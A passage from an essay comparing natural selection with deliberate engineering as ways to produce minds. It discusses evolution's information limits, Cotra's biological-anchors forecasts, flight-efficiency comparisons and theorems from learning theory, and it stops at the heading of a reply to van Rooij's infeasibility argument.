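The other way to measure the search is by its result, the amount of useful design that selection adds to a species in each generation. The unit is the bit, a choice between two equally likely options. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives the example of a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. If selection leaves only the blue-eyed half, the species has gained one bit.

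Worden argues that when each pair of parents has N offspring, a species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. With four offspring per pair, only two can survive in a stable population, so selection removes half of them and the limit is one bit. With eight offspring, the limit is two bits. This limit applies to all of a species' traits combined, including teeth, immune systems and brains.

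The physicist David MacKay thought that sexual species could do far better, and wrote a textbook chapter on the question called "Why have sex?" (MacKay 2002). In his model, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. In a random population, the average animal has G/2 good bits, with a typical spread of about √G/2, so removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.4√G.

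This can continue only if the population reproduces sexually. Sex gives offspring new mixtures of their parents' good and bad bits, so the variation stays large and the next round of deaths brings another gain of the order of √G. Without sex, offspring are near copies of their parents, and the population soon has little variation left. Mutation then restores so little that the gain is only about one bit per generation.

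If G is 6 billion bits for the human genome, √G is about 77,000. At one bit per generation, selection would need six billion generations to set every bit. Our ancestors have had that many since the first neurons only if the average generation lasted about five weeks. In MacKay's model, selection would need roughly a hundred thousand generations.

Selection may not have determined most of the genome. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a 2007 post, Yudkowsky notes that mammals miscopy about one DNA base in a hundred million per generation, and that most selection goes into removing such errors. If selection can remove only about one error per generation, it can maintain about a hundred million bases. That is a thirtieth of the genome, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base. Selection could maintain more if sexual reproduction lets a single death remove several harmful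 mutations.

Worden objects that fitness does not add up as MacKay assumes. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, however good the others are, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. The same goes for a brain, whose cells must connect to the right partners. MacKay calls his own model crude, but criticizes Worden's for ignoring competition, since it lets an animal's genes fix its chance of having offspring whatever its rivals are like. Worden replies that leaving out competition makes little difference, but concedes that his own proof is not rigorous.

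Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, also argues that sexual evolution can take in much more information than asexual evolution, but only if the genetic code for a trait is distributed. This condition fits body size, which depends on many genes with small effects, better than it fits a chain of enzymes. Biologists have not settled on how to measure this information, and Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, proposes a new measure.

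The dispute affects how much evolution could have added to the brain's design since our ancestors were apes. Worden's limit for the brain is less than one bit per generation. By that limit, selection could have added less than 13 kilobytes over two million years, or about a hundred thousand human generations. Many emails are larger than that. If MacKay is right, the limit is too high to be informative.

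The small number of bits shouldn't reassure engineers much, because we can't tell from it how many failures came before the design. A 40-bit password fits into five bytes, but finding it without hints along the way could mean trying about a trillion possibilities. Even if selection had chosen every bit of the human genome, by Cotra's figures animal brains would have performed more than 10³¹ operations per bit, or about thirty thousand times as many as it took to train Grok 4.

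Cotra considered whether training might cost no more than training a genome-sized set of parameters. If so, a model that could learn new video games within minutes would have cost about $2 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried to build one without success, which Cotra took as substantial evidence against the idea. Genome size is also a poor guide to intelligence, since mice and people have about the same number of DNA bases.

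### Yudkowsky's objection

The evolution anchor is the highest of six estimates in Cotra's report. The lowest starts from the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and raises it to about 10²⁸ because today's training methods are less efficient than human learning. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent and put 65 per cent on three estimates that combine the brain's processing speed with the amount of data a neural network needs. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reports that combining the weighted estimates with trends in computing gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052.

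Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. The essay opens with an imaginary conversation with Moravec, who in 1988 projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky mainly argues that biology and engineering use resources differently, so the amount one needed is a poor guide to what the other will need. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AI would arrive in the year when computers could draw 20 watts. How much computing engineers need depends on what they know, so a new method could make the old calculation irrelevant. Yudkowsky thought people could predict that AI would come eventually but not when, though he expected it sooner than Cotra did.

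Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with many criticisms of Cotra's method but defends a more modest use of it. He argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that enough computing to meet even the high estimates will probably become affordable this century, which gives a rough latest date. This answers Yudkowsky best for the evolution anchor, because if repeating evolution would work, discovering a new method can only reduce the computing needed. The argument does not justify a forecast for a particular decade.

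Alexander revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had been nearly right about how much money companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but had expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. The effective computing available for training therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer numbers into an updated version of Cotra's model, the forecast moved to 2030.

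Yudkowsky was apparently right that Cotra's date was too late, but the new kind of method he thought might upset the calculation has not appeared. AI improved mostly through more computing and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error because, as Alexander notes, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a forecast from the human brain alone gives almost the same date.

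### What a ceiling tells a forecaster

Forecasters can use the evolution anchor to argue against the view that making a mind takes more computation than any civilisation could perform. Cotra gave about a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would need more computation than the anchor, and thought 25 per cent defensible. These are personal judgements, and anyone who thinks that evolution was very lucky, or that minds need a richly detailed world to evolve in, would have to give a higher chance.

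We can't use the evolution anchor to predict when AI will arrive, because it is only an upper limit on the computation required. Seventeen orders of magnitude separate the 10²⁴ FLOP of one human life from the 10⁴¹ of evolution. Even if training runs grew fivefold a year, they would take 24 years to cross that range, and the Grok 4 run already used about 500 times the lower figure. Reaching the upper limit wouldn't automatically produce AI either, since someone would still have to write the simulated world and the tests that determine which minds survive.

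The fact that computers are far below the ceiling also doesn't show that AI is far away. Shulman points out that if intelligent search is much faster than blind search, engineers should have a much easier task than evolution did. How much easier depends on the size of the speedup, which may vary between problems.

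## What can a designer do that blind selection cannot, and the reverse?

Engineers can search for designs faster than evolution did, but how much faster depends on what they can do that natural selection can't. If selection can also find some designs that no designer could, a mind might be one of them, and evolution's success would then be weak evidence that engineers can build one.

### Engineers and tinkerers

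In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist Jacob (1977) thought natural selection was more like a tinkerer than the engineer it is often compared to. An engineer has a plan, along with materials and machines meant for the job, and a good one comes close to the best that the technology of the time allows. A tinkerer uses whatever is lying around to make something that works, for example by turning an old bicycle wheel into a roulette wheel.

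Jacob's examples include the lung. Some freshwater fish lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen, so they swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Fish with a larger surface there did better. Pouches formed in the oesophagus and, over many generations, grew into lungs. No engineer would start a breathing organ from a piece of the throat, but selection could only modify what the fish already had.

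The science fiction writer Stanisław Lem criticized evolution in *Summa Technologiae*, his 1964 book on the future of technology. In *Evolution is not all that*, his translator Zylinska (2013) reports that Lem calls evolution short-sighted, miserly, extravagant and chaotic in the book's closing chapter, "A Lampoon of Evolution". Lem also admired evolution, and thought engineers should learn from how much it achieved with such limited means. But most of his complaints point to something a designer could do differently.

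### What a designer can do

A designer can test an idea by reasoning before building anything. Shulman lists nuclear fission, along with fire and supersonic flight, as something that was hard for evolution but easier for people. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and a smaller amount gives off very little energy. An organism that collected a little uranium would have poisoned itself for no benefit, so selection wouldn't have favoured collecting more. Physicists worked out on paper what a chain reaction would need, and had a reactor running in Chicago in December 1942, four years after the discovery of fission.

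Designers can also cross a fitness valley, a stretch of poor designs between two good ones. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, give the appendix as a possible example. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery and antibiotics an infection could kill, so our ancestors might have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection could not get rid of it by shrinking it gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, add that an engineer can start from the goal, work backward to the changes it requires, and make them all together.

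Lem gave a similar explanation for why animals have no wheels. Even the smallest wheel needs an axle and a hub, so there is no useful half-wheel to start from. This example is weaker than it looks, because animals never had much need for wheels, as Lem admitted, and bacteria swim with rotating filaments.

Evolution can cross some valleys. Jacob describes how a cell sometimes copies a gene by accident. One copy can keep doing the old job while the other collects mutations that would otherwise have been harmful. Occasionally these mutations give the second copy a new function, though this process is slower than planning.

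Engineers can take a part from an unrelated design. The Wright brothers, who made bicycles, drove their aeroplane's propellers with chains and sprockets. An animal normally gets its genes only from its own ancestors, so an owl can't acquire a bat's sonar. Lem wanted to combine the constant body temperature of mammals with the ability of some spores and algae to shut down completely and revive, but no lineage has both. However, bacteria exchange genes, and the amoeba *Paulinella* gained photosynthesis by taking in a whole bacterium.

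A designer can also throw everything away and start afresh. Jacob thought the human brain showed what happens otherwise. He believed evolution had put a new reasoning brain on top of an old emotional one without properly connecting them, which was like "adding a jet engine to an old horse cart". But he took this from a theory by the neuroscientist Paul MacLean that most specialists have since rejected. The brain may be better integrated than he thought, so the lung is a safer example. Engineers don't always start afresh, because replacing an old system is expensive, and much of today's software still runs on code that nobody would write now.

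A designer can aim for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and intelligence often has drawbacks. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy, and in newborns it uses about 60 per cent. The width of the birth canal also limits the size of a baby's head. Someone who wants a machine that reasons well can give it as much electricity as they can afford and put it in a building of any size. But they also need a way to tell whether it reasons well, and a badly chosen test can reward machines that are only good at passing it. Natural selection needs no separate test, because organisms that survive and reproduce pass on their traits.

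Finally, a designer can find out why a trial failed, whereas an animal that dies young leaves no record of the cause in its relatives' genes. This was one reason Turing hoped an experimenter would be faster than evolution. The psychologist Simonton (2022) notes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Thomas Edison's lamp filament had to meet several requirements, and that a material often failed only one or two, such as durability. Edison could then look for a material that had the same good properties but lasted longer.

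### Why haven't we evolved that way already?

Bostrom and Sandberg developed a test for proposals to improve the human body or mind. They ask why we have not already evolved the proposed change if it would be an improvement. If nobody can answer, the change probably has a drawback we haven't noticed. They accept three kinds of answer.

One reason a designer might improve on what evolution produced is that circumstances have changed. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but many people today would eat more in exchange for more mental energy. Another reason is that we want something other than what selection favours. Contraception, for example, lowers the number of offspring, which is why people use it.

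The remaining answer is that evolution could not have made the change, or has not had time to. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond takes about twenty times as much energy as a cell gets from the reaction that powers most of its chemistry, so diamond teeth were unlikely to evolve. High-performance silicon chips probably could not have evolved either. Even a useful mutation can take a long time to spread. One that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent and starts in one in ten thousand copies of a gene takes about 9,200 generations to reach half of them, or 230,000 years in humans. One that raises fitness by 10 per cent takes only 92 generations.

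None of these answers requires people to be better engineers than evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution's work to a car. A mediocre mechanic who couldn't build a car can still fit it with tyres for icy roads or turn it into a crude device for collecting rain. The test is therefore useful in medicine, but we can infer less from it about artificial minds, because making a mind is more like building the car. The advantages that carry over to AI are new materials and the freedom to choose a different goal. A developer can use silicon and doesn't need a system that can also digest food, fight infections and raise children.

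Moravec had argued for neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, on the grounds that animals have them. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1976), who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called this argument fallacious because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He added that nature had only recently evolved a way of making improvements by design, by which he presumably meant us. If neurons were the only option open to evolution, their presence in animals doesn't show that they are the best choice for a machine.

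McCarthy's logic is sound, but the leading AI models of 2026 are neural networks, so animals turned out to be a useful guide. He also doubted that a billion times more computing power would be enough without new ideas, which makes design skill more important than Moravec's comparison with animals suggested.

### Is everything evolution can reach open to a designer?

McCarthy was concerned with designs that evolution could not reach. The evolutionary argument needs the converse, that a designer can reach whatever evolution can.

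A designer can always do what selection does: make variants without knowing which will work, then breed from the best. People improved wheat and dogs in roughly this way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Shulman therefore treats evolution as an upper bound on how hard something is to make. A designer with as much time and material as evolution had should do at least as well, because a designer can use both planning and blind search.

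Nobody has nearly enough computing power to repeat evolution's search in full, so it matters whether people can find by planning what selection found by trial and error.

Biologists quote the biochemist Leslie Orgel's rule that "evolution is cleverer than you are" to colleagues who call a trait badly designed, or who say it could not have evolved because they can't think how. Jacob notes, for example, that the light-sensitive cells in the vertebrate eye point away from the light, while those in the octopus eye point towards it. Many writers have called the vertebrate arrangement a blunder, since light has to pass through other cells first. Biologists later found that long cells in the retina guide light through those layers like optical fibres. The arrangement may still be worse than the octopus's, but it works better than those writers assumed.

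Lem's own proposed improvements deserve similar suspicion. He suggested replacing the heart with an electric organ that would pump magnetic blood cells, which he thought would give a steadier flow for less power. Evolution could hardly have produced this, because the blood and the heart would have had to change together. The example illustrates a valley well, but nobody has built such an organ, and a body with magnetic blood might go wrong in ways Lem did not foresee.

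Orgel's rule is a warning rather than a law, since selection has left some bad designs in place, and medicine couldn't work if evolution were always cleverer than people. The rule applies best where the parts of a system depend on one another in ways that nobody has fully traced. Jacob gives the example of three processes in the human body, which clot blood, cause inflammation and help to destroy invaders. Each involves about ten proteins that activate one another in sequence. A fragment left over from one sequence can activate a step in another, or do a job in a quite different process.

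Engineers usually give each part of a design one job, so that they can understand it and replace it separately. In Moravec's account, designers save effort by working out subassemblies first and then combining them, which requires parts that can be separated in this way. Selection works without understanding, so it can produce designs in which everything affects everything else. If good minds have to be like that, designers who work only with designs they understand might never find one.

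Bostrom and Sandberg mention a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, even though doctors were only trying to repair a body that already worked. They also point out that a fault can be hard to tell from a feature. One version of the apolipoprotein E gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common, so an engineer who had studied only old people might have removed it. But these examples are poor evidence about AI, because doctors have to work on a living patient whose design they did not choose, while engineers can choose a simpler design and experiment on copies.

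### Can blind selection learn?

Calling selection blind may also understate what it can do. In *Intelligent design without a creator?*, the computer scientist Watson (2017) argues that evolution can get better at evolving. In his example, if each of an animal's legs needs a separate mutation to grow longer, a taller animal can evolve only by passing through awkward stages with legs of different lengths. If earlier evolution has linked the legs so that one mutation lengthens them all, the animal can become taller without those stages.

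Watson and his colleagues found in computer models that the connections by which genes switch one another on and off can evolve in the same way that the connections in a neural network change as it learns. Past selection strengthens links between traits that were useful together, so later mutations are more likely to produce combinations that work. A lineage can therefore become better prepared, without any foresight, for problems that resemble those its ancestors faced.

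This makes evolution harder to match. A computer rerun of evolution with purely random changes and a poor encoding of designs might do much worse than nature did, because nature's variations had become less wasteful over billions of years. But Watson's account gives engineers no reason to think their own way of learning is inferior. If selection improved by coming to resemble a learning algorithm, engineers who begin with one have skipped that step. His results come from models, and it is unclear how much of the evolution of real animals they explain.

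### Campbell's thesis

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that people gain new knowledge by blind variation and selective retention, meaning that they try ideas without knowing which will work and keep those that do. If so, design includes blind selection and is not an alternative to it.

Campbell used "blind" to describe trying options without knowing which will work, and such a search need not be random. Someone looking for a key may open every drawer in order without knowing which one holds it. Simonton, who became the theory's most active defender, admits that he once confused blind with random. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but he never defined either term precisely.

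Simonton has since supplied a definition that uses three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, is how likely an idea is to come to mind at the start. The second, *u*, is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. He then defines how creative and how "sighted" the idea is:

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

sightedness = *p* × *u* × *v*

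A perfectly sighted idea comes to mind at once (*p* = 1), works (*u* = 1), and was known in advance to work (*v* = 1), so its creativity is zero. An idea with *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5 scores about 0.41 for creativity and less than 0.05 for sightedness. On these definitions, very creative ideas have to be mostly blind.

This makes Campbell's thesis precise, but also true largely by definition, because an idea counts as creative only if its success is a surprise. An engineer who uses a standard formula to choose the beams for a new bridge scores zero for creativity, even if the bridge is sound. The evolutionary argument depends on whether designs work, not on whether they surprise anyone. The formula for sightedness is also odd, because it gives a low score to an idea that was slow to come to mind, even if its inventor could tell as soon as it arrived that it would work.

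Evidence from creative careers doesn't help much either. Simonton once predicted that people who produce more work would have more successes but not a higher success rate, and several studies challenged this. He now thinks the prediction distorted Campbell's theory, which was about single thoughts, not finished works.

Many critics object that creative people are guided by what they know. The psychologist Robert Sternberg compared the theory to a "conventional religious faith". The philosophers Maria Kronfeldner and Paul Thagard also reject the theory, although Simonton says they disagree with each other about what it means for an idea to be guided. *The Principle of Blind Variation* gives the usual reply that the knowledge that guides us came from earlier trial and error. That may be where knowledge comes from, but it doesn't make every later choice blind. For example, a doctor who prescribes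 a well-tested drug isn't guessing, even if the first person to try the drug was guessing.

If Campbell is right anyway, the evolutionary argument would survive, as it does if Wasserman is right about inventors, but it would rest more on quick trials than on foresight. Foresight would improve with the number of earlier attempts, so it would be weakest for a kind of thing that nobody had ever made. Physicists could plan a reactor because they had learned how matter behaves from generations of experiments. The first people who tried to build a mind had much less earlier work to learn from.

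### Who wins at flight?

Moravec's comparison with flight is one of the few that people have tested with measurements. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares two animals with ten machines on two measures. The first is how far a flyer travels on a given amount of energy. The second multiplies this distance by the flyer's weight, so that moving a heavier flyer the same distance on the same energy counts as more efficient.

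| | Distance for its energy (metres per kilojoule) | Weight × distance for its energy (kilogram-metres per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 1,490 | 111.7 |

The butterfly wins on distance by a factor of about 200, and the drone wins on weight times distance by a factor of about 50. Before AI Impacts added the drone in 2022, the albatross led on the second measure too, beating the 747 by a factor of between 1.7 and 7.7. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the original results, summarized them as "Evolution mostly won."

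The drone's victory is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the length of a 56,000-kilometre flight by the energy in one full battery charge. But the drone recharged from sunlight in flight, so a longer flight would have raised its score without any change to the aircraft. The US Army put the flight at 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the batteries filled once a day, the drone's score falls to about 1.8 kilogram-metres per joule, within the albatross's range of 1.4 to 3. Counting the sunlight that drove the motors directly would lower it further. AI Impacts also leaves out the energy the albatross gets from the wind, so neither score measures the flyer's design alone.

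Neither measure includes speed. A 747 carries hundreds of people across an ocean in a few hours, which no bird can do, and its designers accepted high fuel use to achieve that. Besides flying, an albatross has to grow from a chick, find food and reproduce. AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence, partly because none of these flyers was optimized only to save energy.

The rate of improvement is more encouraging for engineers than the final scores. Measured by weight times distance, the 747-400 did about fifteen times as well as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Engineers made that improvement in less than ninety years, while birds have been flying for more than a hundred million.

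### Choosing the cases

AI Impacts chose its flyers informally, starting with the 747, the albatross and the butterfly and then looking for especially efficient machines. With ten machines and only two animals, the sample was more likely to include an exceptionally efficient machine than an exceptionally efficient animal. A researcher who had spent as long looking for efficient birds might have found a better one.

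The choice of tasks can also decide the result of a comparison between evolution and engineers. An earlier plan, AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), lists 32 tasks, including swimming, jumping, pumping blood and liver function. Almost all are things that organisms do, so a comparison based on this list would leave out most of what only engineers have achieved, such as nuclear power. A list from an engineering textbook would have the opposite bias.

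Fission is a stronger example of what a designer can do than fire is, because the theory of fission came before the working device. No other species is known to light fires, but people used fire long before anyone understood combustion. They probably learned by trial and error and then taught one another, so fire is better evidence for the power of culture than for foresight.

Living things repair themselves better than machines do. A cut heals without a surgeon, and a salamander can regrow a lost leg. Engineers have made materials that seal small cracks, but no car can grow a new wheel. Even Lem thought the constant replacement of cells would be a better principle than the engineer's spare parts if evolution applied it consistently. Evolution does not apply it to most of the brain's neurons, which last a lifetime and are not replaced when they die.

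Organisms are good at repair partly because they have to build themselves, out of food and at body temperature. Engineers have rarely needed to make machines that build or repair themselves, because people can maintain them. When a chip in a data centre fails, for example, a technician can replace it, and the AI model can keep running from a copy. Machines' weaker self-repair is therefore only a minor obstacle for a mind that people look after, though it is a serious one for a machine that must survive alone.

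Building a mind might be like building aircraft, where engineers succeeded by using engines and ignoring feathers. Or it might be like redesigning the body's interconnected clotting and immune reactions, which researchers still can't do after decades of study. Moravec's choice of flight assumes the first, and a biologist who thinks mainly about cells may assume the second. Flight is the better comparison in one respect, because people judge both aeroplanes and artificial minds by what they do and don't require them to work like the natural version.

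## Do any theorems settle the comparison?

Comparisons with flight or the immune system depend on which examples someone picks. A theorem about search would avoid this problem, and researchers have proved several that seem to bear on evolution, design or artificial minds. But every theorem is about a simplified model, so it applies to real minds only as far as its assumptions do.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

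The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wanted to prove that Darwinian evolution can work, at least for software. In his model, which he calls metabiology, an organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is also a program. It takes the current organism as its input and outputs a new one, as *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) explains. If the new organism is fitter, it replaces the old one.

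Chaitin measures progress with the Busy Beaver function, BB(N), the largest whole number that a program of N bits can output. There is no limit to the ingenuity that naming large numbers can take. A program can add, then multiply, then raise to powers, then use an operation that grows faster still. BB(N) eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate, so no fixed method can keep up with it.

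*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) describes the three ways of reaching fitness BB(N) that Chaitin compared. The figures below ignore constant factors.

| Method | Mutations needed | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, which never builds on earlier results | 2ᴺ | 10³⁰ |
| Cumulative random evolution | Between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| An ideal designer | N | 100 |

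If each of the 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures in Baum's estimate counted as one try, exhaustive search would have reached only about level 100 to 133.

Cumulative evolution is much faster because it can approach Ω (omega) in small steps. Ω is the probability that a program whose bits come from coin tosses will eventually stop. The first N bits of Ω are enough to calculate roughly BB(N), so an organism can become very fit by storing a close underestimate of Ω.

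Finding such an estimate is like weighing an object lighter than a kilogram with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a kilogram and so on. You add each weight in turn and take it off if the total is heavier than the object. After N weighings, you know the object's weight to N binary digits.

The ideal designer knows this method and tries the weights in order, so N mutations are enough. Random evolution has to wait for the right weight to turn up. Specifying the k-th weight takes about log₂ k bits, and random bits match a given string of that length about once in k tries. The waits add up to about 1 + 2 + … + N, or roughly N²/2. The true figure is somewhat higher because each mutation also has to mark where it ends. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) gives it as N² multiplied by a power of log N.

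The difficulty is in telling whether an organism will ever finish running. Each organism runs every possible program until enough have stopped to account for its estimate. If the estimate is too high, too few programs ever stop, and the organism runs forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually stop. Chaitin therefore gives his model an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers this question correctly.

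Chaitin's model of evolution cannot run on a real computer because it needs an oracle, which nobody can build. His result also counts only the mutations, not the large amount of work needed to test them. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) adds that for something like an operating system, it is hard even to define a test that doesn't rely on human users.

Later work removed the need for an oracle by giving programs a time limit, so anyone can test a program by running it until its time is up. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Abrahão proved a similar result for these programs, which need about n²(log n)² mutations to reach n bits of complexity. The result still doesn't include the amount of computing needed for all those tests.

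Chaitin's random evolution also has an advantage that real evolution may lack. His mutations can rewrite the whole organism by any rule, and simple rules turn up most often. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* notes that the process would take exponential time if all rules were equally likely. Cells sometimes copy whole genes as well as changing single letters of DNA, but nobody has shown that their mutations are as powerful as Chaitin's.

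His designer is just as unrealistic, because it knows exactly which mutation to try next, and an engineer who wants to build a mind does not have that knowledge. The difference between N and N² is therefore how much someone would save by knowing every step in advance, and someone who knew less would save less.

### What selection can learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. In his theory of evolvability, published in full in 2009, an organism responds to its circumstances, for example by switching on a gene when certain chemicals are present. Valiant describes the circumstances by n yes-or-no facts and assumes that every combination has an ideal response. An organism's fitness is how closely its responses match the ideal ones, averaged over the circumstances it meets.

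In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and each variant meets a limited sample of circumstances. Selection keeps a variant that does better or, if there is none, one that does about as well. Valiant calls a class of ideal responses evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any member of the class in a number of steps that grows like a power of n, such as n² or n³, and not exponentially.

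Vitaly Feldman worked out in 2008 exactly how much this process can learn. A student trying to discover a hidden rule could, without seeing any worked examples, propose guesses and hear roughly how well each one agrees with the rule on average. Computer scientists call this method learning by correlational statistical queries. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states Feldman's two theorems, which are that evolution can evolve whatever this student can learn efficiently, and that this student can learn whatever evolution can evolve. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to cases where the ideal response gradually changes.

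Some rules are easy for the student with examples and hopeless for the other student. Suppose a lamp is wired to some of 30 switches and lights up when an odd number of the connected switches are on. This rule is a parity function. There are about a billion possible wirings.

A student who sees examples can treat them as simultaneous equations. Suppose a smaller lamp has three switches. It lights when only the first switch is on, so the first is connected. It also lights when the first and second are on, so the second makes no difference and is not connected. If it lights when the second and third are on, the third must be connected. For 30 switches, 30 well-chosen examples are enough if none contains a mistake.

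Selection acts only on an overall score, which in this case doesn't show how close a wrong wiring is to the right one. Suppose that every combination of switches is equally common, and that an organism has the right wiring except for one switch. That switch is on half the time, so the organism's response is wrong half the time. An organism with a completely different wiring is also wrong half the time. Selection therefore can't favour the nearly correct organism, and the exact wiring has to arise by chance. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013), a survey of Valiant's work, gives the general result that no efficient method that relies on statistical queries can learn parity.

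This makes precise one of the designer's advantages, being able to find out why a trial failed. The theory also supports the assumption that a designer is at least as capable as blind selection. In Valiant's model, a learner with enough examples can work out the average scores that selection relies on, and so can learn everything that evolution can. Engineers have many examples of intelligent behaviour because people have written so much down, whereas evolution had none to learn from.

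But engineers don't get this advantage automatically. If their training method uses only average scores, it has the same limit as selection.

The parity result depends heavily on the assumption that all combinations of switches are equally common, and natural environments are rarely that uniform. If each switch were on only a tenth of the time, an organism that was wrong about one switch would respond correctly 90 per cent of the time, and one that was wrong about two would respond correctly 82 per cent of the time. Selection could then favour the organism with fewer errors.

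No one has shown that intelligence depends on rules like parity. Selection could hardly have built a particular 30-switch rule into our brains, but people can work one out from examples because they can count and reason. So what selection can build directly is a poor guide to what evolved minds can learn.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which seem to rule out any general advantage for designers. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarises them, all search methods that meet certain conditions do equally well on average over all possible problems. One condition is that a method never examines the same candidate twice.

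A small example shows why. Suppose each of three designs, A, B and C, either works or fails, which makes eight possible problems. A searcher tries A and finds that it works, which leaves four of the eight. B works in two of those four, and so does C. The result for A therefore doesn't help the searcher choose what to try next, and a careful planner can do no better than someone who picks at random.

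The calculation treats all eight problems as equally likely. Under that assumption, foresight is useless and natural selection is no better than guessing. But when there are many designs, nearly all possible problems have no pattern connecting how well one design works with how well similar ones do. For example, fewer than one in 500,000 strings of binary digits have a description that is shorter than the string itself by 20 bits or more.

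In the real world, by contrast, a small change to a wolf's legs or a mollusc's eye usually has a small effect. Natural selection and engineers can both exploit such regularities.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proposes replacing the assumption that all problems are equally likely with one that favours patterns with short descriptions. Learning algorithms that favour simple explanations can then do better than guessing. The ideal form of this preference can't be computed, but practical approximations exist.

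This answers the theorems, but a problem with structure can still be hard. A combination lock has a very simple structure, in which one combination opens it and all the others fail, yet there may be no better method than trying them all. Parity rules also have short descriptions, and selection can't find them. So we can dismiss the idea that no searcher is better than any other, but we still don't know whether the space of possible minds has the kind of structure that helps a searcher.

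The theorems do show that a search method succeeds because it suits its problem. A designer's advantage comes from knowing something about the task, even if, as Campbell thought, people first got that knowledge by trial and error.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI is infeasible

The most ambitious theorem in this area would rule out human-like AI in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but deny that engineers can therefore expect to reproduce it. They argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that it soon exceeds any realistic supply of time and computers.

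They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to act like a person. The program has to fit into K bits of memory. Each situation is a string of n binary digits, and some of the possible behaviours in that situation are human-like. Ingenia works under ideal conditions:

- The data consist of real situations paired with what people did in them, with no errors or bias, and Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows.
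- Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that behaves like a person is guaranteed to exist.
- Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding a program that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would.

Even a tiny margin would count, such as 1/n², which is one in a million when n is 1,000. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even on these terms, it must be harder for real engineers.

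The proof uses a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you a source of examples, each consisting of a string of digits and the answer yes or no. They promise that either a small, fast program can predict every answer, or no small program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. The argument then goes as follows:

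1. Suppose that a fast learning method for Ingenia's task exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if the strings were situations and the answers were human behaviour.
3. Run it many times and test each resulting program on new examples.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, there is none.
5. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible. So there is no fast learning method for Ingenia's task.

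Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also think that building a mind piece by piece would fail, because if engineers could make the pieces and join them efficiently, they would have an efficient way to make the whole.

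### Guerzhoy's reply

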